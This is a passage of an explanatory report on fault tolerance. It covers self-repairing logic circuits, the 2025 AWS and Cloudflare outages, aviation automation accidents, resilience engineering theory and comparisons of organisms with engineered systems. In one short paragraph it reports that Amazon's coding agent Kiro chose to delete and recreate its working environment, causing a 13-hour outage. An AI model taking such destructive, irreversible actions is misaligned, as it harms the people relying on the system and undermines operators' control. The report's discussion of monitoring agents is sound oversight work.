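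Reloading doesn't help with a permanently broken gate, because the old tables depend on it. A learned rule has a clearer purpose in that case, especially if the device has no computer that could run gradient optimisation. But for random wirings, the researchers found that each output gate also needed its average error as an input. Calculating that error requires correct answers to compare with the gate's outputs. They describe the repair as free of global supervision, but these answers have to come from outside the damaged circuit. A full list of answers for a 12-bit task would take about 6,000 bytes, and for larger circuits the list would soon be impossible to store.

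Barylli and colleagues were inspired by the idea that surviving cortex takes over the work of damaged areas. Makin and Krakauer dispute that idea, but the circuits' recovery is evidence about programmable gates whether or not the cortex works this way.

### Faults in the repair rule

In the experiments, faults affected only the gates' tables, never the repair network, its working memory, its messages or the wires. On a real chip, radiation could flip bits in any of these, and the network's weights are a much larger target than the tables. If all gates read the weights from one shared memory, a fault there could make every gate carry out bad repairs, which would be a common-mode failure. Giving each gate its own copy would avoid this but would multiply the memory needed by about 250.

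Faults could also be harder to detect on a real chip. The rule reads the gates' tables, but a physical gate can be stuck at 0 while its table is still correct. Without an error signal from the outputs, the rule might miss the fault.

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (2021) tested what happens when some cells in an automaton follow a different rule, trained to mislead their neighbours. In an automaton whose cells agree on which handwritten digit they form, replacing as few as 1% of the cells was often enough to make the rest settle on the wrong digit. An automaton that grows a picture of a lizard was more resistant. With 10% hostile cells, the lizard sometimes lost its tail, but turning it red took about 60%. The researchers suspect that the digit cells are easier to mislead because they must be able to change their answer when new information arrives from distant cells.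 A repair rule for circuits also needs some of this flexibility. Random faults should do less harm than cells trained to mislead, but these experiments didn't measure how much less.

A smaller rule would be less exposed. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, 2025) describes an update rule built out of logic gates. The rule for growing a checkerboard needs only five gates. When the researchers permanently disabled a large block of cells, the pattern still formed around it, although training had not included damage. But an outline of a lizard took 577 gates, and the researchers found that training became unstable and hard to scale up.

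### From 240 gates to a real chip

Commercial FPGAs contain thousands to millions of truth tables, and Barylli and colleagues call their results a proof of principle. Their program also wastes more computation as circuits grow, because it doesn't take full advantage of how few wires each gate has. More importantly, the rule can't change the wiring. On a real FPGA, many settings determine how wires connect, so a fault in one of them could cut off a healthy gate. The researchers say the main open problem is adding, removing and rerouting wires.

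Even a complete solution would apply only to chips with rewritable logic. Most large AI models run on GPUs, whose gates are fixed at the factory, so a data centre would still have to replace a broken GPU.

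## Cloud outages, aircraft automation and resilience engineering

Some of the worst data centre failures happen when every chip is working. In October and November 2025, small software faults at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cloudflare each disrupted much of the internet for hours. Automatic systems for updating, checking and repairing the services made both failures worse, and engineers ended the outages partly by switching some of that automation off. Resilience engineers had already described similar problems with automation in aircraft cockpits.

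### An empty address record

AWS rents out computers and software over the internet. Many of its services in Northern Virginia, its largest region, depend on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find the database through DNS, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that these machines change so often that software has to keep the DNS records up to date.

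One program, the planner, regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three identical workers at separate sites put the plans into effect, and any one of them could do the job alone. The outage began when two workers got in each other's way. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was:

1. Worker A picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts applying it unusually slowly.
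2. The planner writes more plans, and worker B quickly applies plan 110 everywhere.
3. Worker A reaches DynamoDB's main record and replaces plan 110 with plan 100. Its check is now out of date, and it does not check again.
4. Worker B tidies up by deleting very old plans, including plan 100, which is now in use.

DynamoDB's domain name then had no IP addresses. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped all three workers from applying any later plan. The fault was the gap between checking a plan and applying it, the error was the empty record, and the failure began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, when programs could no longer connect to DynamoDB. Having three workers protected AWS against losing one of them, but it also made this fault possible because one worker could overtake another.

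Engineers identified the DNS records as the source within 50 minutes and had restored them by 2:25 am.

### Twelve more hours

The outage lasted until 2:20 pm, so more than four-fifths of it came after this repair.

The first delay was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. Its management software holds a "lease" on every physical server and renews it every few minutes. Without a lease, a server can't start new virtual computers. Renewing a lease requires the DynamoDB database, so leases had been expiring for two and a half hours while the database was down. When it came back, the software tried to renew them all at once.

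Suppose a manager can process 100 requests a minute and each request expires after 10 minutes. It can clear a queue of 1,000 in time. In a queue of 5,000, most requests expire before their turn and rejoin at the back, so the manager stays busy but completes few of them. AWS, which calls this congestive collapse, had no established recovery procedure. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 am and restarted selected managers, which emptied their queues. All the servers had leases again by 5:28 am.

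This exposed a second backlog, in the software that connects new virtual computers to the network. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, began using new computers before their connections worked. An automatic health checker, meant to protect the system, then mistook healthy equipment for faulty and removed it from service, returned it when the next check succeeded, and removed it again. The extra work slowed the health checker, and the delayed checks triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. At 9:36 am engineers turned off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the connection errors.

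Two smaller failures were similar. Redshift, a data-analysis service, automatically tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. It couldn't start the replacements, so some customers' systems stayed unusable until the next morning. AWS's support site moved to another region as designed, but a subsystem there returned invalid account data and locked customers out. The site was designed to bypass the subsystem if it failed to respond, but not if it responded wrongly.

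AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove and to test the recovery of server leases.

### An oversized file for a bot detector

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. One of its filters is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file of "features", the traits of a request that it uses to calculate the score. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to all its machines to keep up with attackers.

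On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare caused a query to return duplicate entries, which enlarged the file of features the company uses to detect bots. According to Cloudflare (2025), the software had reserved memory for 200 features, far more than the 60 or so in use, and the new file exceeded that limit. (The company says the file doubled in size, but going from about 60 features to over 200 would more than triple it.) The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed and returned error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away real visitors. As in the CrowdStrike outage the year before, an update to a security product had gone to every machine at once.

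An automated test caught the errors within three minutes, but the engineers took about two hours to become confident of the cause. The permissions change was reaching the database gradually, and only the updated parts produced bad files, so each new file could be good or bad. As a result, the whole network kept recovering and failing again. This is unusual for an internal fault, so the engineers suspected an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, went down at the same time.

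Cloudflare's diagnostic software also slowed the network by using a lot of processing power to add details to each error report. Most customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that was down. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that many websites could not move away from the company's services during the outage.

At 13:05 UTC, engineers routed two internal services around the broken software. At 14:24 they stopped the automatic production of new files, then inserted an old one by hand and restarted the traffic software. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, three hours after the first errors, although a rush of logins then overloaded the customer dashboard. Restoring an old file is the same remedy as returning to a checkpoint in a training run. If the engineers had left the automation on, it would have replaced the restored file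 within five minutes.

Cloudflare promised to check its own files as strictly as it checks its users' input, and to add more "kill switches" for turning features off. It had another outage on 5 December (ThousandEyes, 2025). Cloudflare traced it to an emergency security change, during which a kill switch triggered a dormant bug.

Both accounts come from the companies responsible. Software engineer Lorin Hochstein, quoted in Elezea's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025), observes that companies usually say too little because each detail gives critics something to attack. Cloudflare published the line of code that crashed. AWS disclosed less, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* points out that its summary did not address why recovery took so long. The Register blamed the departure of experienced staff. The timeline shows how one delay led to another,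 but not whether a more experienced team would have been faster.

### Eighteen incidents in the air

Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, calls the AWS outage a benchmark for failures in which one breakdown disables many apparently unrelated services. He pairs it with a study by Rayo and colleagues (2025), who reanalysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents using automation-centred process tracing. This method follows how mismatches between the people, the automation and the actual situation develop and are resolved.

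One automatic system can hide another's misbehaviour by compensating for it until the aircraft is in an unusual state that is harder for the crew to recover from. Hidden links between systems can also turn backups into a single point of failure.

An accident near Amsterdam in February 2009 illustrates both findings. A Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 had two instruments that measured its height above the ground, and during the landing approach the left-hand one wrongly showed −8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, relied on that instrument and cut the engines to idle as if the aircraft were touching down. The autopilot used the right-hand instrument, which was accurate, and kept the aircraft on its descent path by raising the nose, so the path looked normal while the speed fell. The crew noticed too late, and nine people died. The second instrument did not prevent the accident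 because the autothrottle did not compare the two readings.

Automated safeguards also misled crews in the incidents that Rayo and colleagues studied. Missed alarms could delay diagnosis, and false ones could prompt the wrong action. Automation could even override a crew's attempt to recover, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, when software relying on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts.

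Other findings concern whether the crew can understand and respond to a problem in time. Pilots can miss an important alert when there are too many. They may be unsure which system controls what, and automation may hand control back to them late and abruptly. Yet the crews were central to resolving the problems, largely by turning automatic systems on or off. AWS's engineers did the same when they disabled the failover.

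The study can't show that automation makes flying more dangerous. All eighteen cases were incidents or accidents, so they leave out the flights on which automation prevented one. The findings establish what can go wrong, but not how likely it is. Similar problems in a cloud service suggest that they aren't limited to aircraft.

### Running out of room to manoeuvre

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility tries to explain why systems that cope well with ordinary trouble can suddenly collapse. He assumes that resources are always finite and that conditions keep changing, and from this he derives ten "proto-theorems" about how units adapt. A unit can be anything from a program to a hospital department. Surfing Complexity's *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) calls the idea a conceptual leap for software engineers, who tend to leave people out of what they call the system.

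Each unit has a limited range of responses, which Woods calls its capacity for manoeuvre. A unit is saturated when current demands use up all of this capacity. The risk of saturation therefore depends on how much capacity remains compared with what the unit will need next. A unit can be close to its limit while its service still looks normal.

A group of machines behind a load balancer shows how this happens. If N machines each run at a share u of their full capacity and m of them drop out, the others must each run at

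new load = uN/(N − m)

If ten machines are running at 60% load and two drop out, the load on the rest rises to 75%. It reaches 86% after a third is lost and 100% after a fourth. Users may not notice anything up to this point, but losing a fifth would require the remaining machines to run at 120%, and the service would fail. A health checker that tests each machine separately doesn't track how many others have been removed, so it could remove the fifth. AWS's planned limit on removals therefore makes sense.

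When a unit nears saturation, it needs timely help from its neighbours. Woods (2019) gives the example of urban firefighting, where a commander who waits until the need for more crews is certain has asked too late. Commanders therefore hold some crews in reserve and try to avoid committing everyone at once. Neighbours can also make things worse. For example, crews who spray a fire from opposite sides may endanger each other, even if each is doing its own job well.

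Woods distinguishes three ways in which adaptation breaks down, and all three occurred in the 2025 outages:

- **Decompensation.** Trouble grows faster than the unit can respond. EC2's lease managers fell further behind the harder they worked.
- **Working at cross-purposes.** Units pursue local goals that conflict. The health checker removed equipment to protect customers from dead machines, while engineers were trying to restore capacity.
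- **Getting stuck in an outdated approach.** A unit acts on a picture of the world that is no longer true. AWS's slow worker relied on its old check, and Cloudflare's engineers spent time on an attack that wasn't happening.

The successful responses also fit the theory. AWS held back background jobs in Lambda, its service for running short programs, to keep capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer. This reduced the load on one unit, but people had to decide which work could wait. Woods argues that systems are generally more brittle than their owners realise, but fail less often than one would expect because people make up for the shortfalls. If he is right, a good record may reflect the staff more than the design, and an organisation that cuts "surplus" staff could remove its reserve without knowing it.

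Erik Hollnagel's four abilities give a simpler way to examine the same events.

| Ability | AWS | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Had no procedure for the collapse of the lease managers | Did not guard against an oversized file of its own making |
| Monitor | Detected the health-check trouble 82 minutes after connection errors began | Caught the first errors within 3 minutes |
| Respond | Restored the DNS records in under 3 hours, but the rest took nearly 12 more | Suspected an attack at first; restored most traffic after 3 hours |
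| Learn | Planned recovery tests and a limit on automatic removals | Planned stricter file checks and more kill switches |

Cloudflare was better at monitoring than at interpreting what its monitors found, a difference that a single score for "resilience" would hide. But the list of abilities doesn't explain why one of them failed or how much of each is enough. An investigator who knows an outage happened will always find something the company failed to anticipate. Woods's theory goes further because it identifies remaining capacity as a quantity an operator can watch before anything fails.

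### What Woods asks of AI agents

An AI agent has already contributed to an outage at AWS. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a tool for analysing customers' costs had been down for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem.

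Both explanations can be true, because the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose it. Resilience engineers would also ask whether anyone could have foreseen the deletion in time to stop it.

Woods borrows a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1950 about the danger of literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts correctly according to its model of the world, but can't detect whether that model matches the world it is in. AWS's slow worker applied its plan correctly, but the plan was for a situation that no longer existed. A language model has a far more detailed picture of its surroundings, but it can also act on an outdated one, and the consequences are larger when it has more authority.

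He first asks for displays of what agents will do next, which he calls What's Next diagrams. These should put upcoming actions in the context of everything else that is going on, so that people can keep pace when events speed up. He says that only custom-made examples exist so far, and that no tools work at large scale. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* lists what a cockpit display should convey, including the automation's current targets, the limits on its ability to reach them, whether its data are valid and how to intervene.

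A language-model agent's next steps are harder to display than an autopilot's. The agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, so any list of its next steps is only a forecast. The display would be more dependable if ordinary software blocked any unlisted step until a person had seen it. This blocking would slow the agent down, so an operator might use it only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions.

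Woods also wants agents to give early signs that they are nearing their limits, and to adapt before they reach them. The signs might be a growing backlog, repeated failures of the same tool, or a conversation that has almost filled the amount of text the model can read at once. Software outside the model should track these signs, because a language model can write fluently while it is failing. Someone also has to be free to take over, since sending an alarm to an engineer who is already handling five others only moves the saturation from the agent to the engineer.

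The third request is for tests of coordination under disruption. Testers would interrupt a job shared by people and agents, then observe how well they adjust and whether they can resume while the effects linger. For example, a test might cut off an agent's access to a database halfway through a repair, bring in an engineer who has not followed the work, and measure how long the engineer needs to find out what the agent has already changed. A benchmark that scores one agent on an undisturbed task can't measure this.

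People would also need to change the agents' roles and authority as a situation develops, much as pilots switch automatic systems on and off. Woods says that this now places heavy demands on people, who get little support.

These proposals rest mainly on experience with pilots, operators and conventional software, and need testing with language models. Woods cites a study in which AI assistance improved performance on some problems and harmed it on others, depending on their difficulty. Having the AI explain itself did not improve the joint performance of person and AI. A display of upcoming actions differs from an explanation, but its designers can't assume that more information will lead to better decisions.

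### Safety-II and its critics

Hollnagel argues that because people can adapt, investigators should study successes as well as failures. Safety-I is his name for the traditional aim of having as few things as possible go wrong, and Safety-II is his name for the aim of having as many things as possible go right. If one operation in 10,000 fails, traditional investigators study that one, while Hollnagel would also study the other 9,999 to learn how people made them succeed.

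Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-edited the field's first book with Hollnagel and Woods but became a leading critic of Safety-II. Her 2020 paper *Safety III* argues that Safety-I is a caricature of safety engineering, because engineers in aviation and nuclear power analyse hazards before they build anything, rather than just waiting for accidents and then looking for a broken part or a careless person. She also objects to relying on operators to adapt when engineers could have designed the hazard out. In her approach, designers identify the states that could lead to a loss, then impose constraints on machines, people and managers to keep the system out of those states.

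Her criticism fits the start of the AWS outage well. An empty address record is an obvious hazard, and the rule "never delete the plan in use" would have prevented it without anyone having to adapt. AWS's planned protections against incorrect DNS plans are constraints of this kind. Cloudflare could likewise have rejected a file with too many features and kept the previous one.

Hollnagel replies that Safety-II is meant to complement the older approach, not replace it. Woods argues more convincingly that designers with finite resources can't constrain every hazard in a world that keeps changing. The later stages of the AWS outage support him to some extent. An analyst might have foreseen the lease collapse, the network backlog or the false health checks, but foreseeing all of them in that order would have been much harder. Engineers had to work out a response during the night. The two approaches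 conflict mainly when they compete for the same money, or when one becomes an excuse for neglecting the other.

Resilience is also difficult to measure. Under Woods's definition, it appears only when something surprises the designers, and a test they planned does not surprise them. Analysts also risk circular reasoning if they call a system resilient because it survived and brittle because it collapsed. Woods answers that they can measure the risk of saturation in advance. This works where capacity is easy to measure, as with machines behind a load balancer or the distance an aircraft's control surface can still move. It is much harder with an engineer's knowledge or the trust within a team.

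Some internet companies deliberately cause small failures in their live systems. Woods supports this for much the same reason he supports Mission Control's rehearsals, which is that staff practise general skills such as recognising an anomaly and deciding which functions to preserve. A company can time how quickly they do these things, but this measures resilience only indirectly, since a team could become fast at handling the failures it stages and remain slow at others.

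Woods lists three reasons that organisations give for not investing in the ability to handle surprises: such events are rare, prevention is improving, and past responses were poor only because someone broke the rules. He rejects all three. The first reason deserves more weight than he gives it, because spare capacity is expensive. Running machines at 60% load instead of 90% requires 50% more machines for the same work, even when nothing fails. His theory explains why a system needs some reserve, but not how much is worth paying for.

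## Studies comparing organisms with engineered systems

Woods applies one theory to fire crews, hospitals and software. Other researchers, mostly biologists and control engineers, have directly compared living things with machines. They disagree about whether the two survive damage for the same reasons, and about whether increasing robustness in one place always reduces it in another.

### Complexity that a wind tunnel would not reveal

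In 2002, the physician Marie Csete and the control engineer John Doyle argued that advanced machines and organisms have become alike in how they are organised, although their parts have little in common. One of their examples was the Boeing 777, which has about 150,000 subsystem modules and roughly 1,000 computers. Without most of these modules, the aircraft would have about the same lift and cruising speed in a wind tunnel, but it needs them to cope with real flight. The bacterium *E. coli* has about 4,000 genes, of which biologists had classified fewer than 300 as essential in the laboratory. Csete and Doyle thought much of the rest probably helps the cell withstand changing conditions.

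In "Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity" (2002), Marie Csete and John Doyle considered protocols, the rules for how parts connect, more important than the parts. In Lego, the protocol is the snap that joins the bricks. It lets a child combine any bricks, old or new. But slight damage to one important snap can make a toy fall apart, and a better snap would be hard to introduce because it wouldn't fit the bricks people already own. The way cells read genes to make proteins is also a protocol, and evolution has hardly changed it.

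The most complex protocols are for feedback, which makes a reliable whole out of unreliable parts. Suppose an amplifier multiplies its input by A, and a feedback loop subtracts a fraction c of the output from the input. Then

output = A × (input − c × output)

which gives

output = input × A/(1 + cA)

If c is 0.1 and A is 1,000, the output is 9.90 times the input. If wear cuts A to 500, the output is still 9.80 times the input, so losing half the amplifier's strength changes the result by only 1%.

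Feedback has a price, which the engineer Hendrik Bode worked out in 1945. Let S be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of a given frequency ω. Feedback dampens the disturbance if S is below 1 and amplifies it if S is above 1. For a broad class of systems,

∫ log S(ω) dω = 0, taken over all frequencies

If feedback halves disturbances across one band of frequencies, it has to double them across another band of the same width, or amplify them less across a wider one. Someone adjusting a shower that responds slowly can correct a gradual change in temperature, but may make a quicker one worse by reacting too late. Csete and Doyle described this as a conservation of fragility. A designer can't remove the fragility, but can move it to frequencies where disturbances are rare.

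They saw a similar pattern in medicine. The body keeps its internal conditions steady, which makes it a good habitat for parasites. It therefore needs an immune system, which can attack the body's own liver. A transplant can replace the liver, but the patient then needs drugs that suppress the immune system, and these increase the risk of infection. The medical examples are suggestive, but Bode's theorem doesn't prove that every biological defence creates an equal weakness.

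### What robustness costs

The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano developed a broader theory of robustness in the 2000s. He defined robustness as a system's ability to maintain its functions despite disturbances, and distinguished it from homeostasis, which maintains a system's state (Periyasamy, Gray and Kille, 2013, *The bottom–up approach to defining life*). Tardigrades, animals about a millimetre long or less, show the difference because some species survive drought by drastically changing their state. They lose nearly all their water and shut down their metabolism, then revive when it rains.

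Kitano identified four sources of robustness: feedback control, alternative ways to perform a function, modules that contain damage, and buffers that keep small variations from affecting the whole. He argued that each gain in robustness brings fragility elsewhere, lower performance or greater use of resources. For example, a modern airliner handles turbulence far better than the Wright brothers' aircraft did, but a total loss of electrical power could be disastrous for the airliner and would not have affected the older aircraft. Similarly, a metabolism that protects people against famine may make them prone to diabetes when food is plentiful.

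Some evidence supports a trade-off between robustness and performance. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, showed that networks with linear dynamics cannot maximise both at once. *Performance and robustness analysis reveals phenotypic trade-offs in yeast* measured both across strains and growing conditions and found negative correlations between them, but cautioned against generalising. Despite these results, a badly designed system can often improve in both respects, because not every existing system is already at the limit.

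### Firebreaks in the wrong place

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, used an imaginary forest to explain how protection against expected trouble can increase the harm from unexpected trouble. Each square of a grid is either empty or holds a tree. If a spark lands on a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the average share of squares that still hold a tree afterwards.

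If the trees are planted at random, the yield is highest when they fill about 59% of a large grid. Above that density, most trees belong to one connected mass that a single spark can destroy. A designer who knows where sparks are likely to land can plant much more densely and leave lines of empty squares as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle did this on a 32 × 32 grid with sparks concentrated in one corner. Their program added one tree at a time, always in the square that gave the highest expected yield. Firebreaks emerged, and the yield exceeded 90%.

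A single row of 12 squares is enough to show the weakness of such a design. Suppose a road runs past the first four squares, and each of them has a 24% chance of receiving the spark. Each of the other eight has a 0.5% chance. The owner can afford two firebreaks, so the row holds ten trees. The best places for the firebreaks are squares 2 and 4. This leaves two single trees near the road and a block of eight trees beyond it. The average loss is

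0.24 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.04 × 8 = 0.8 trees

The table compares this layout with evenly spaced firebreaks.

| Firebreaks | Average loss if sparks land near the road, as expected | Average loss if sparks are equally likely everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Squares 2 and 4 | 0.8 trees | 5.5 trees |
| Squares 4 and 8 | 2.3 trees | 2.8 trees |

The optimised layout loses about a third as much as the even one when the forecast is right and twice as much when it is wrong. It is also sensitive to small flaws. A tree growing in square 4 raises the average loss from 0.8 to 5.4 trees, even if the sparks land where the owner expected.

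Carlson and Doyle call this combination highly optimised tolerance. Their forest has high yields under the conditions it was designed for, but is extremely sensitive to design flaws and to changes in where the sparks land. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) argues that complex systems are inevitably "robust yet fragile". Language models with a super weight also fit this description. In Woods's terms, the firebreaks provide robustness but no resilience.

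A designer can reduce the fragility by accepting a lower yield, such as by planting fewer trees and leaving wider gaps. Later analysis of the model showed that a designer who puts extra weight on avoiding very large fires can make them much less likely. The risk of disaster therefore depends on the goal as well as the forecast, and an owner who maximises the average yield accepts some of that risk.

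It's less clear how well Carlson and Doyle's model of highly optimized tolerance describes real systems. They acknowledge that it has little to do with forest management. *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (2005) found that historical fire records agree with the theory, but the main pattern, many small fires and a few enormous ones, also appears in other models. Carlson and Doyle consider this pattern the least important feature of their theory. A stronger test would change the conditions and check whether the system fails as they predict.

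### Why cells have few exact spares

Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally made the best-known case for degeneracy in 2001. They collected examples at every level of biology, and Tieri and colleagues list several of them. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, different proteins can fold into equivalent shapes, and different antibodies can recognise the same microbe. Whitacre adds that cells can break down glucose by two chemical pathways, which have different overall effects but can replace each other if necessary.

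Natural selection helps explain why exact copies are less common. If two genes do the same job, a mutation that disables one causes no immediate harm, so selection does little to remove the mutation. Over many generations, one copy is likely to decay unless it acquires its own function. Two genes that overlap only partly can both last, because losing either harms the organism. Edelman and Gally concluded that degeneracy is both a result of natural selection and a condition for it, since selection acts on differences between parts.

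The examples show that degeneracy is widespread, but not how much of an organism's robustness it provides. A designer would also need to know whether parts with partly overlapping functions work better than the same number of identical spares.

### Passing spare capacity along a chain

Whitacre and Bender (2010), in *Networked buffering*, proposed a reason why they might. Suppose an office has four translators who each speak two foreign languages and can do one job a day. In one version of the office, two speak French and German, and the other two speak Italian and Spanish. In another, the pairs overlap in a ring: French and German, German and Italian, Italian and Spanish, Spanish and French. Both versions have two speakers of each language.

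Normally one job arrives in each language each day, but one day there are two Spanish jobs and no French one. In the first office, one of the translators who speak French and German has nothing to do, and a Spanish job goes undone. In the second, the translator who usually does French takes the German job, the one who usually does German takes the Italian job, and the one who usually does Italian helps with Spanish. The spare capacity in French covers the extra Spanish work, even though the translator freed from French speaks no Spanish.

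Four jobs can be divided among four languages in 35 ways, of which the first office can handle 9 and the second 15. The gap widens as the offices grow. With eight translators and eight languages, the figures are 81 and 255, and with twenty of each they are 59,049 and 1,048,575.

Whitacre and Bender compared redundancy with degeneracy in a simulated cell. Each gene makes one protein, which can bind to at most two kinds of target and has a fixed capacity to divide between them. The environment determines how many targets of each kind need binding, and the cell counts as unfit if too many remain unbound. In the redundant version, proteins come in groups with identical abilities, while in the degenerate version their abilities overlap only partly. Both versions have the same total abilities. After the researchers disabled some genes, the remaining proteins tried small random changes in how they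 divided their capacity and kept those that helped.

The degenerate cells survived more combinations of disabled genes, and their advantage grew with the size of the cell. A second test ruled out long chains by letting only proteins that shared a function with the lost ones respond. The degenerate cells then did no better than the redundant ones. About half of their robustness came from the chains, which implies that they were roughly twice as robust as the redundant cells on this measure. The other comparisons appear as graphs, without exact figures.

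Whitacre and Bender note that researchers studying yeast also attribute about half of its tolerance to gene loss to such distributed effects. The agreement is encouraging, but yeast and the simulation differ in many ways, and distributed effects in yeast need not come from chains of this kind. The model also makes switching easy, since a protein can change its role without penalty and contributions from different proteins simply add up. In the translators' office, three people have to change jobs to cover one shortage, and a mistake anywhere in the chain would leave a job undone.

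One advantage of separate groups is that a shortage in one doesn't spread to the others. If demand for Spanish keeps growing in the first office, the French and German speakers can still do their usual work. In the ring, the extra Spanish work can draw people away from other languages, so the office needs a rule for which jobs to protect. Whitacre and Bender accept that plain redundancy works well in predictable conditions.

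They also argue that their result is evidence against the idea that robustness is a conserved quantity. The result shows that rearranging the same abilities can make a system more robust to one kind of damage without extra parts. But it doesn't contradict Bode's theorem, which concerns how feedback affects disturbances of different frequencies. And they didn't test the degenerate cells against every other kind of disturbance, so some hidden fragility could remain.

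### A bacterium and an operating system

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems*, compared the network of which *E. coli* genes regulate which others with the call graph of the Linux operating system, which records which functions call which others. Zimmer (2010), in *Linux Versus E. coli*, gives the number of Linux functions as 12,391.

The researchers sorted genes and functions into three levels. "Master regulators" control others but are not controlled themselves, "middle managers" both control and are controlled, and "workhorses" are controlled but control nothing. They also compared modules, each made up of everything that one master regulator controls, directly or indirectly.

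| Feature | *E. coli* | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the upper two levels | under 5% | over 80% |
| Modules that overlap | 5% | about 80% |
| Typical control of a workhorse | by one or a few genes | by many functions |
| Oldest parts | mostly workhorses, little changed | often in the upper levels, heavily rewritten |

The difference comes largely from reuse. A programmer who needs to copy a block of memory calls an existing function. If 40 modules use that function, an improvement to it benefits them all, but a mistake can break them all, which is a common-mode failure. Live Science's *Life-Like Computers Would Crash Less, Study Shows* reports that errors in heavily used Linux routines have led to crashes. A programmer who changes such a routine also has to check that it still works for everything that calls it. No one checks a mutation in *E. coli*, and Zimmer explains that selection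 favours separate modules because a single mutation then does less damage.

The study measured structure and history, not how well the two systems withstand the same damage. The contrast it found also depends on which network the researchers chose, since *E. coli*'s metabolism reuses parts heavily. Tieri and colleagues describe a "bow tie" in metabolism, where the cell breaks down many nutrients into 12 basic molecules and a few energy carriers, then builds everything else from them. Like a shared Linux routine, this narrow middle makes new combinations easy but is also a weak point.

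Pang and Maslov (2013) found more similarity when they counted how often each gene appears across about 500 bacterial species and how often each software package appears on more than 2 million Linux computers. Both sets of frequencies followed the same mathematical pattern, with an extra peak for components that nearly every genome or computer has. Genomes and software collections can therefore resemble each other in how often they include each part while differing in how those parts control one another.

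### Why evolved solutions may not transfer

A bacterial population can survive a failure rate that would be unacceptable in many engineered systems. If the cells double in number each generation and 1% of them die from internal faults, the population still grows by 98%. An airline could not operate if one flight in a hundred ended in the loss of the aircraft. When biologists call *E. coli* robust, they often mean that the lineage survives, while an engineer usually has to keep a particular machine working.

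Evolution also has no specification. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, even if that means a shorter or less reliable life. Pacific salmon deteriorate and die soon after they spawn, which selection can favour if it allows them to produce more young. A designer who copies a mechanism from an animal therefore has to check what the mechanism was selected for.

Old compromises can last because evolution can only modify what already exists. In mammals, a nerve that runs from the brain to the larynx first goes down into the chest and loops around a large artery. In a giraffe, this detour is several metres long. Engineers can start over, but often they don't because too many other things depend on the old design, as with decades-old software or the way Lego bricks connect. Evolution and engineering therefore differ in degree here.

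Robustness can make the parts of an organism worse. *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* (Frank, 2007) models one trait that performs a task and another that protects it from disturbances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a version of a protein that takes less energy to make saves 2% of an animal's energy but causes defects that reduce its offspring by 10%. If the energy saved is worth about 2% more offspring, selection removes this version. But if a repair mechanism corrects nine defects in ten, the loss falls to 1% and the version spreads. The animal now has worse proteins and depends on the repair. Some of an elaborate repair mechanism may therefore compensate for poor parts that survived only because of the repair, so its complexity doesn't always show that the original problem was hard. A machine with better parts might not need as much repair.

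*Debunking the idea of biological optimisation* rejects the idea that evolution steadily improves performance. It argues that organisms are survivors of stress tests, and that plants are very robust because they are not very efficient. On this view, a designer who copies nature should expect to give up efficiency. This is hard to reconcile with treating organisms as highly optimised, though both views may be right about different traits. For example, a bird needs efficient wings to fly, but a plant can waste much of the sunlight it receives.

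Finally, organisms have to maintain and reproduce themselves without the factories and backups that machines rely on. Danchin (2008), in *Bacteria as computers making computers*, compares the genome to a program and the rest of the cell to the machine that runs it, but points out that computers do not make computers. A dividing cell has to copy the program and renew the machine. Unlike a training cluster, it cannot restore itself from a saved copy.

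### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Engineers usually divide a system into parts with fixed inputs and outputs, then combine them. Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this works poorly for intelligent systems, which change their surroundings and are changed by them. They build on a law that the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s, which says that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it faces. In bits,

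least uncertainty in the outcome = variety of disturbances − variety of responses

or zero if the responses have more variety. With eight equally likely disturbances (3 bits) and only four responses (2 bits), at least 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the controller can't always produce the same outcome. The law sets a minimum. It doesn't guarantee that a system with enough responses will choose the right one.

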